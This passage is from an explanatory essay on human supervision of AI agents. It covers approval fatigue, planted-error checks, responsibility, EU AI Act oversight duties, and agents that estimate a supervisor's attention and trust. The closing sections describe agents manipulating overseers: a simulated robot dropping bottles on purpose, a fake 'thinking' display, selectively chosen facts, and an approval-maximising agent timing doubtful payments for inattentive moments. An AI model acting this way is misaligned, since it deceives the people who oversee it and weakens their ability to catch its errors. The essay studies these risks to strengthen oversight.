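Limiting requests to actions that can't be undone saves a lot of time. Suppose the finance manager's agent asks for approval 120 times a day and she needs 30 seconds to read each request properly. That takes an hour. If the agent asks only about the six actions she can't undo, it takes three minutes, and she is more likely to read the requests. But the agent or its developer has to classify the actions correctly, or a dangerous one will go through without a request.

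### Making approval require thought

Another remedy is to make approving take more effort. Mitchell and colleagues propose prompting supervisors at high-stakes moments with "reasoning probes", short questions such as what assumption the approval rests on or what evidence would change their mind. They also propose that supervisors record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation.

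Their paper argues for these measures without testing them, but other researchers have tested the second in a related setting. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a system that gave them wrong assessments. They were less accurate if they saw the assessment before making their own judgement. Deciding first therefore seems to protect people from a bad recommendation.

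Having supervisors form their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation may not help when the recommendation is good. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, students who inspected products with a strong system overruled it too often and did worse as a result. A measure that strengthens people's confidence in their first judgement could make them overrule good recommendations more often. Supervisors also have to do much of the task themselves, so an employer might use the measure only for a random sample of cases.

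Writing down reasons takes less effort, but the time still adds up. If it takes the manager one minute per request on top of the reading, she would spend nine minutes a day in total on six requests and three hours on 120. She might also type "matches the order" every time without checking, so the question would only slow down her approvals. It would be harder to fake an answer she can only get by looking, such as the amount on the original order.

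Tomašev and colleagues propose building friction into the agent. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. An agent with a wide zone does anything its safety rules allow. If it delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third, a misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain. Under "dynamic cognitive friction", an agent should notice when a permitted instruction is ambiguous, and then challenge it or ask a human to verify it.

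A supervisor would then see few requests, each with a specific doubt to settle. But the agent has to detect when it is uncertain, and an instruction that it confidently misreads will not trigger a question. Tomašev and colleagues propose the idea as a design requirement and report no experiment, so nobody can say yet how many questions such an agent would ask or how many mistakes it would prevent.

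Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to help an employer tell careless approvals from careful ones. If the manager catches 70% of wrong invoices when she checks carefully, the chance that she misses five planted ones in a row is about 0.2%. An employer could therefore detect unread approvals quickly, without waiting for real losses. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and employers could use the data for performance reviews.

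### The moral crumple zone

Named owners and approval steps both create a record of who agreed to what. If the agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the log will show the manager's name and when she clicked, but not the 119 other requests she had that day. The danger is that she becomes a "moral crumple zone", a term Douer and Meyer borrowed from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish points out that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the human one protects the technology by leaving the nearest operator to take the blame.

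One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose condition they misunderstood. She argues that the public focus on their mistakes obscured how the automation had shaped the situation, partly by leaving pilots with less practice at flying by hand.

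In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), the philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that the humans in charge of a machine such as a self-driving car remain responsible for what it does. He accepts that the machine can act in a limited sense, but argues that it does so as part of a collaboration that humans initiate, supervise and manage. He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child may do most of the work while the adult watches and would step in if necessary, but we would hold the adult more responsible.

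These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Nyholm's depends on what people do, while Elish describes people who are called supervisors but have little control. At a company, executives may choose the agent, its developer may set its limits, and the manager may only click to approve. In that case she has initiated nothing and manages very little, so by Nyholm's reasoning responsibility falls mostly on the executives and the developer. His reasoning applies much more directly to the Matplotlib operator, who set up the agent and could have stopped it.

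Baum and colleagues also distinguish answering for something from being at fault. They argue that a person who sets an agent's rules must answer for what it does, by explaining their choices to the people affected, even if they did nothing wrong, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This seems a reasonable demand on someone who deploys their own agent. It would be unfair to an employee who had no say in the rules, which seems consistent with the argument, since she never had that opportunity.

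### When it is fair to name an owner

Naming someone as the owner of an agent's work is fair only if they have enough knowledge, time and authority to prevent the harm they will answer for.

Knowledge means that the owner can find out what the agent is about to do and has something independent to compare it with. A manager who sees only the agent's summary lacks this knowledge. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for people who partly caused their own ignorance, as the Matplotlib operator did.

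If a manager needs five minutes to check an invoice carefully and receives 100 a day, checking them all would take more than eight hours. Her employer can reduce the number, accept that she will check only a sample, or hire another person to help, but it can't fairly expect her to check all 100 carefully. Tomašev and colleagues raise the same issue for people who supervise several agents, asking how many one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

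Authority means that the owner can stop the agent before the harm occurs and will not suffer for doing so. A stop button is of limited use to a manager whose bonus depends on how many invoices she clears. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and rewarding good oversight. They also recommend that outputs be approved by someone who does not benefit from the approval. A company can arrange this, but most people with a personal agent cannot, because the person approving its output is also the one whose time it saves.

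These conditions make blame fair, but they don't guarantee good checking. The pilots who reported feeling accountable checked more than colleagues using the same automation.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions law. It requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

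These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but a law that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that pays invoices or answers email would usually not count as high-risk, so even then Article 14 will not cover most supervisors of personal and office agents.

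The two articles are clearer about knowledge and authority than about time, because neither sets a minimum time for checking. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise governance rules in general for listing what overseers must do but rarely addressing whether they can realistically do it at each decision. But Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. According to Baum and colleagues, setting an agent's rules in advance and inspecting its work afterwards would arguably satisfy it, provided the agent still hands over to a person when those rules require it.

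## Agents that model the supervisor's state of mind

Rules that a supervisor sets in advance work the same way whether she has just sat down or has approved 100 requests that day. An agent could instead estimate how closely she is reading and adjust its behavior, for example by asking a question when she seems to be clicking without looking. Researchers call such an estimate a mental-state model or theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the human ability to infer what other people believe, want and intend.

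Many current agents don't model their supervisor's state of mind. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), which presents a dataset on how people collaborate, notes that agents built on language models often respond to instructions without working out how their partner's intentions and state of mind change. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that developers design agents to display their own processing, with little regard for the person who has to follow it.

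### What the agent would have to estimate

According to Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, an agent has to infer people's goals, notice gaps in their knowledge, and tell their mistakes from deliberate changes of plan. A supervisor's attention and trust matter too, and perhaps also who she thinks is responsible. For the finance manager's agent, these estimates might look like this:

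| What the agent estimates | Possible signals | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Her instructions and past corrections | Ask which of two readings she meant |
| Knowledge | Which documents she has opened | Explain that the supplier has new bank details |
| Expectations | The plan she approved | Warn her before departing from it |
| Attention | How fast she responds, where she looks | Ask a specific question, or wait |
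| Trust | How often she overrules the agent | Show why a recommendation may be wrong |
| Who is responsible | Which decisions she says are not hers | Refer the decision to someone else |

Goals are probably the easiest of these to infer. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested an agent called Tomcat in a grid world with locked doors, keys and gems. In one scenario, a simulated supervisor walks to a red door and says "Can you get the red key?" The gem behind that door is also behind a yellow one, so the agent should bring both keys. Across 20 scenarios, 12 of them with incomplete or ambiguous instructions, two of the three language models tested, when given worked examples, did about as well as 52 people in the agent's role. But bringing a second key unasked helps only if the agent has inferred the goal correctly. Otherwise it is work outside the task, which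 Reddit users often complained about.

Beliefs about responsibility are harder to infer. The Matplotlib operator habitually told the agent not to ask, which was a clear sign that they expected it to deal with comments. But this didn't show whether the operator would accept responsibility for what the agent wrote.

Once the agent has estimated the supervisor's state of mind, it has to choose what to do. Mirsky and colleagues list its options as acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and handing over control. The firefighting agents that handed morally sensitive decisions to a supervisor considered what was at stake, but not whether the supervisor was in a fit state to decide.

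### A robot that estimates trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a system in which a robot infers how much a person trusts it and uses that estimate to choose its next action. The robot and the person clear a table that holds three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object instead. The team gains 1 point if the robot moves a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses 4 points if the robot drops the can, 9 if it breaks the glass and nothing if it drops a bottle. The team gets no points for an object the person moves.

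The robot can't observe trust directly, so it assigns a probability to each level of trust from 1 to 7. One part of the model describes how trust, θ, changes after an outcome e, such as successfully moving a bottle:

θₜ₊₁ ~ N(αₑθₜ + βₑ, σₑ)

In words, the new level of trust follows a bell curve, and the centre of that curve depends on the old level and on what just happened. The other part of the model links trust to behaviour. The more someone trusts the robot, the higher the chance of success, b, that they give it with a particular object. The probability that they let it continue is

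P = S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

The function S turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 0.5, and higher numbers into higher probabilities. For the glass, the expression in brackets is 3b − 9(1 − b), which is 0 when b is 0.75. Someone who thinks the robot has a 90% chance of moving the glass safely will let it try 86% of the time. If they think the chance is 60%, they will let it try 14% of the time.

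The robot also uses this link in reverse. If the person stops it from taking the glass, the robot treats low trust as more probable. It then picks the action with the highest expected score over the rest of the task, taking into account how each action would change the person's trust. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden.

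Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first. They tested 201 people online with videos and 20 with a real robot. The robot that modelled trust began with the bottles and left the glass until people had seen it succeed. People stepped in to save the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often with the real robot, and the teams scored significantly more points.

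However, the experiments didn't include a robot with a fixed rule to move the bottles first, which might have done just as well. The model that included trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than a model without it. The robot never failed in these tests, so every intervention was a mistake. Intervening less is an improvement only if the agent is as reliable as this robot was.

Chen and colleagues therefore also simulated a robot that breaks the glass 90% of the time, so that people ought to step in. This robot reaches for the can first, to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person lets it continue, it drops the bottles on purpose, lowering their trust so that they will probably rescue the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, its score averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot programmed to maximise trust. No people took part, so the simulation shows the strategy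 the model produces, not how anyone would react to a robot that repeatedly drops bottles.

*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) later applied the same idea more directly to supervision. It explicitly treats the person as a supervisor, and the robot plans its route using an estimate of the person's trust, which affects whether they take over.

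### Is the finance manager paying attention?

An agent could track attention in a similar way. Suppose the finance manager's agent puts the chance that she is attentive at 0.6 before she responds to an invoice. She then approves it within a second. The agent assumes that she does this 20% of the time when she is attentive, perhaps because she recognises a regular bill, and 80% of the time when she isn't. The chance that she was attentive is now

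(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27

Before paying an invoice, the agent can ask the manager a specific question, such as how many chairs were on the original order. Suppose that asking raises the chance that she is attentive to 0.9 and costs 6 euros of her time. In the earlier invoice example, a careful check saves 14 euros on average, so if she catches no errors when she is inattentive, her attention is worth 14 euros per invoice.

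Before the fast approval, asking is worth (0.9 − 0.6) × 14 = 4.2 euros, which is less than it costs. After the approval, it is worth (0.9 − 0.27) × 14 ≈ 8.8 euros, so only then should the agent ask. Asking is worth its cost when the chance that she is attentive is below 0.47.

Assume that the agent starts from 0.6 again with each invoice. For every 100 invoices, the averages are:

| When the agent asks | Questions | Errors caught (of 5) | Losses prevented minus cost of questions |
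|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 2.10 | 840 euros |
| About every invoice | 100 | 3.15 | 660 euros |
| After a fast approval | 44 | 3.07 | 962 euros |

An agent that asks only after fast approvals catches nearly as many errors as one that asks every time, with fewer than half the questions. But 12 of its 44 questions interrupt a manager who was paying attention, and it misses eight cases in which she approved slowly while thinking about something else.

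The gain is also easily lost. If she knows her suppliers well enough to approve half of all invoices within a second while attentive, a fast approval lowers the estimate only to 0.48. Asking is then worth 5.8 euros, which is less than it costs. An agent that still assumed the share was 20% would ask 62 questions per 100 invoices and leave the company 11 euros worse off than if it had never asked. Asking is also worth less when the agent is more accurate. If one invoice in 40 is wrong, a question after a fast approval is worth only 4.4 euros.

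Another simplification is to treat every question as equally burdensome. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that every request draws on. The 40th question of the day may therefore burden the reviewer more than the first and do less to restore attention. Even a harmless question can annoy people. In a 2023 study of human-robot teams, people experienced a robot's questions about their intentions as interruptions, although the researchers measured no effect on their work.

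If the invoice isn't due until next week, the agent might do better to wait. *Hybrid Attention Estimation Pipeline for Adaptive HRI Using an Expressive Robotic Head* (2026) describes a robot that pauses when a person has looked away for some time and continues when they look back. The researchers tested it with ten people, who were asked, for instance, to look at a phone. A robot can detect that kind of distraction much more easily than an agent can detect that someone is staring at an invoice without reading it.

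### Showing people what the agent believes

A mental-state model might also help if the agent showed it to the supervisor, who could then correct a misunderstanding. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested part of this idea in an online game. The participant moved a worker to one of four stations, and an agent called the fetcher had to bring the right tool there. Only the participant knew which station was the goal, so the fetcher had to infer it from the worker's movements. Finishing in fewer steps counted as a better result for the pair.

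The fetcher started with a probability for each station. Whenever the worker moved away from a station, it multiplied that station's probability by 0.05, then rescaled all four to add up to 1. A single step away from three of the stations would raise the fourth from 25% to 87%. The fetcher treated a station as the goal only when its probability exceeded 95%, so it would need a second such step, which would raise the probability to 99%. No station's probability ever fell to zero, so the fetcher could correct its guess if the worker took an odd route.

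One group of participants never saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, another always saw this, and a third could see it by clicking a button. After exclusions, 279 people remained, and each had played four scenarios three times.

Seeing the fetcher's beliefs made no significant difference to the number of steps (p = 0.965), the time taken (p = 0.928) or ratings of mental workload. Amitai and colleagues report that it improved how people perceived the collaboration, though satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). Their claim rests on participants' written answers, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers then reviewed. In those answers, 36% of participants who never saw the fetcher's beliefs described being confused by its behaviour, while 49% of those who always saw them described deliberately trying to steer it.

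Steering is relevant to oversight because it means people used what they saw to influence the agent. But the evidence that the collaboration felt better is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The fetcher inferred the goal in all three groups, so the experiment tested only whether displaying a mental-state model helps, not whether having one does.

### Switching the model on and off

An earlier experiment did vary whether the agent had a mental-state model. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had people make burgers with an agent in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model. In one version, it regularly updated a short description of the person's habits, such as a preference for orders that were about to expire, and adapted its plans to them. The other version lacked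 this feature.

Each participant played three games with each version, without knowing how the versions differed. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of four communication arrangements. After exclusions, 68 people remained in the data. The table shows the average of each person's best score.

| Who could send messages | Without mental-state model | With mental-state model |
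|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Only the agent | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Only the person | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Neither | 177.22 | 180.83 |

The mental-state model made no significant difference to the scores. Teams did worst when messages went both ways and best when there were none, perhaps because reading and sending them took attention away from cooking. Most people who could write to the agent sent less than one message per game on average. They paid more attention to what it did than to what it wrote.

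Before involving people, Zhang and colleagues had each version of the agent play ten games with a simple software partner. The average score was 136 with the mental-state model and 115.5 without it. Scores varied so much between games that a gap this large could easily be chance (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.12), although Zhang and colleagues call the result conclusive. So it isn't clear that the model worked well enough to help anyone.

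Participants nonetheless felt that the agent understood them better when it had the model (p < 0.001, a small effect of 0.34). They seem to have judged this by how well it coordinated with them, such as whether it avoided repeating tasks they were already doing. Feeling understood may make working with an agent more pleasant, and in two of the groups people also found the game easier. But neither this experiment nor the one by Amitai and colleagues had a supervisor check the agent's work or measured how many errors people caught.

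### Does adapting to people help them catch errors?

The closest evidence on errors comes from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), which studied AI assistants that give advice. Each participant answered 30 questions. For each question, they gave an initial answer, saw the assistant's recommendation and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

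Trust strongly predicted what people did when they disagreed with the assistant. Doctors diagnosing patients accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant adapt to each person's trust. It gave reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8, and reasons in favour of its answer when trust was below 5. They tested this with a language model and 60 people who answered school science questions. The figures cover cases in which the person had first disagreed with the assistant.

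| | Assistant doesn't adapt | Assistant adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |

In experiments with a simulated assistant, giving people counterarguments only when their trust was high generally helped more than giving them every time. Making overly trusting people wait ten seconds before answering also reduced their acceptance of wrong advice, so even a simple intervention can help if it is well timed.

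These comparisons cover only moments of high or low trust, and the assistant's behaviour may itself have changed how much people trusted it, so the two columns could describe somewhat different people or questions. The assistant also relied on people rating their trust after every question, which few supervisors would put up with. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the interaction alone, the best of their five methods had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings. None had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting moments of high or low trust.

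Adapting to a person's state of mind can therefore reduce errors if that state is known, but an agent would usually have to infer it, and these attempts to do so worked poorly. The participants had also answered each question themselves before seeing any advice, whereas the finance manager normally sees the agent's work first.

None of these experiments asked people how responsible they felt. The idea that a mental-state model would make supervisors feel more responsible, or help them catch more errors in work an agent has done for them, is only an inference from related findings. Such a model could even have the opposite effect. A supervisor who knows the agent will stop her when her mind wanders has less reason to monitor her own attention, and may come to see staying alert as the agent's job.

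### Fast clicks and slow reviews

In the invoice example, the agent treats a slow approval as a sign of attention. Evidence from software development suggests this inference can be badly wrong. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Yet reviews took 3.5 times as long to complete, probably because the code spent longer waiting in a queue. A model based on time alone would have shown these reviewers becoming more careful.

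The agent's own behaviour can also produce misleading signals. *Attune* (2026) presents a tool that lets robot operators label and explain records of where they looked. One participant got bored when a robot was stuck and paid attention again as soon as it seemed to have found something. Another said that most of the time they couldn't understand what the robot was trying to do. An agent that interpreted a wandering gaze as carelessness might ask the supervisor to concentrate when the supervisor couldn't follow its work.

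Developers can't easily fix this by asking people what they were thinking. Several participants in the *Attune* study doubted their own explanations, because they already knew how the recording ended and might have been justifying their behaviour after the fact. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, no single measure showed whether someone was really overseeing the agent.

An agent can reduce the ambiguity by choosing actions that reveal more, as Chen's simulated robot did when it reached for the can. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a method that chooses actions partly by how much the robot expects to learn about a person's goal. The paper warns that such a robot may keep exploring whatever it is most uncertain about, even when this is unlikely to reveal the goal. An agent that did the same could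 tire its supervisor with questions that reveal nothing useful. A question with a checkable answer, such as how many chairs are on the order, is more informative than how quickly she clicks.

### Watching the person who watches

To estimate attention, an agent has to record how its supervisor works, including how long she spends on each invoice and perhaps where she looks. This is more intrusive than testing her with planted errors, because it covers everything she does, not just a few test cases.

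It could also make the signal it depends on unreliable. If the manager learns that fast approvals lead to questions, or that her employer sees her attention scores, she can wait ten seconds before each click. In the invoice example, a slow approval raises the estimate from 0.6 to 0.86, so the agent would leave her alone. The agent would then have worse information than before, and she would have lost time without reading more carefully.

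A company could limit these problems by keeping the estimates on the manager's own computer, deleting them once the payment has gone through, and not using them to judge her performance. It would lose some information it might reasonably want, such as whether anyone is checking its payments at all, but it could find that out with less monitoring by planting a few errors.

Mirsky and colleagues suggest a design that could help with misreadings. A language model proposes interpretations of what a person thinks or wants, and a separate, explicit record tracks the evidence for each one and how uncertain it is. If the agent showed the manager this record, she could correct the agent when it mistook her familiarity with a supplier for inattention. Nobody has tested whether supervisors would take the time to make such corrections, and the experiment with the fetcher gives little reason to expect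 that displaying an agent's beliefs alone would improve results.

### Relying on an agent that seems to understand

In the kitchen experiment, people felt better understood by an agent that did not help them score more. A supervisor who takes this feeling as a sign of competence may expect fewer errors and check less, even though the agent is no more accurate than before. For example, an agent can predict very well which invoices the finance manager likes to see first and still misread the amounts on them.

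Zhang and colleagues did not measure reliance, so their study does not test this concern. But the concern fits Mirsky and colleagues' argument that an agent using natural language can appear confident, warm and empathetic whether or not it is competent, and that these signals can encourage people to delegate without good evidence. They propose that agents base statements of confidence on how well they have performed on the task at hand. The finance manager's agent could report how many of its recent invoices were wrong, which would be more informative than a remark that it knows she is busy.

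### Influencing the supervisor

An agent that can predict how a supervisor will react can also choose actions to produce the reaction it favours. Chen's simulated robot dropped bottles to make a person more cautious, which deceived the person, though in their own interest. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes earlier work in which a robot that takes trust into account could manipulate people in ways that harm its relationship with them in the long run.

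In a mild example from Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, one version of the assistant displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds when people's trust was low, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't improve their decisions. The researchers say their methods should not be used to manipulate people, and they recommend telling users when a system is modelling their trust.

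An agent can manipulate someone without saying anything false. Mirsky and colleagues point out that it can change a person's decision by choosing which true facts to show. The finance manager's agent might mention that a supplier has been reliable for ten years but leave out that its bank details changed yesterday.

How an agent uses an estimate of its supervisor's attention depends on its goal. An agent that aims to prevent wrong payments will ask a question when the chance of attention falls to 0.27. If developers have trained an agent to get as many invoices approved as possible, the same estimate signals a good time to submit a doubtful one, and better estimates would make that agent more dangerous. Training that rewards approvals could favour such timing without anyone deliberately programming it, just as it could favour summaries that are easy to skim.

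Mirsky and colleagues recommend judging such systems by whether people delegate, verify and intervene appropriately, instead of by whether they approve. An employer could also limit what the agent may do with its estimates. The agent could use them to add questions when the manager seems distracted, but not to skip an approval step she has required or to choose when to submit a risky payment. A wrong estimate might then waste some of her time, but it could not remove a check she was counting on.
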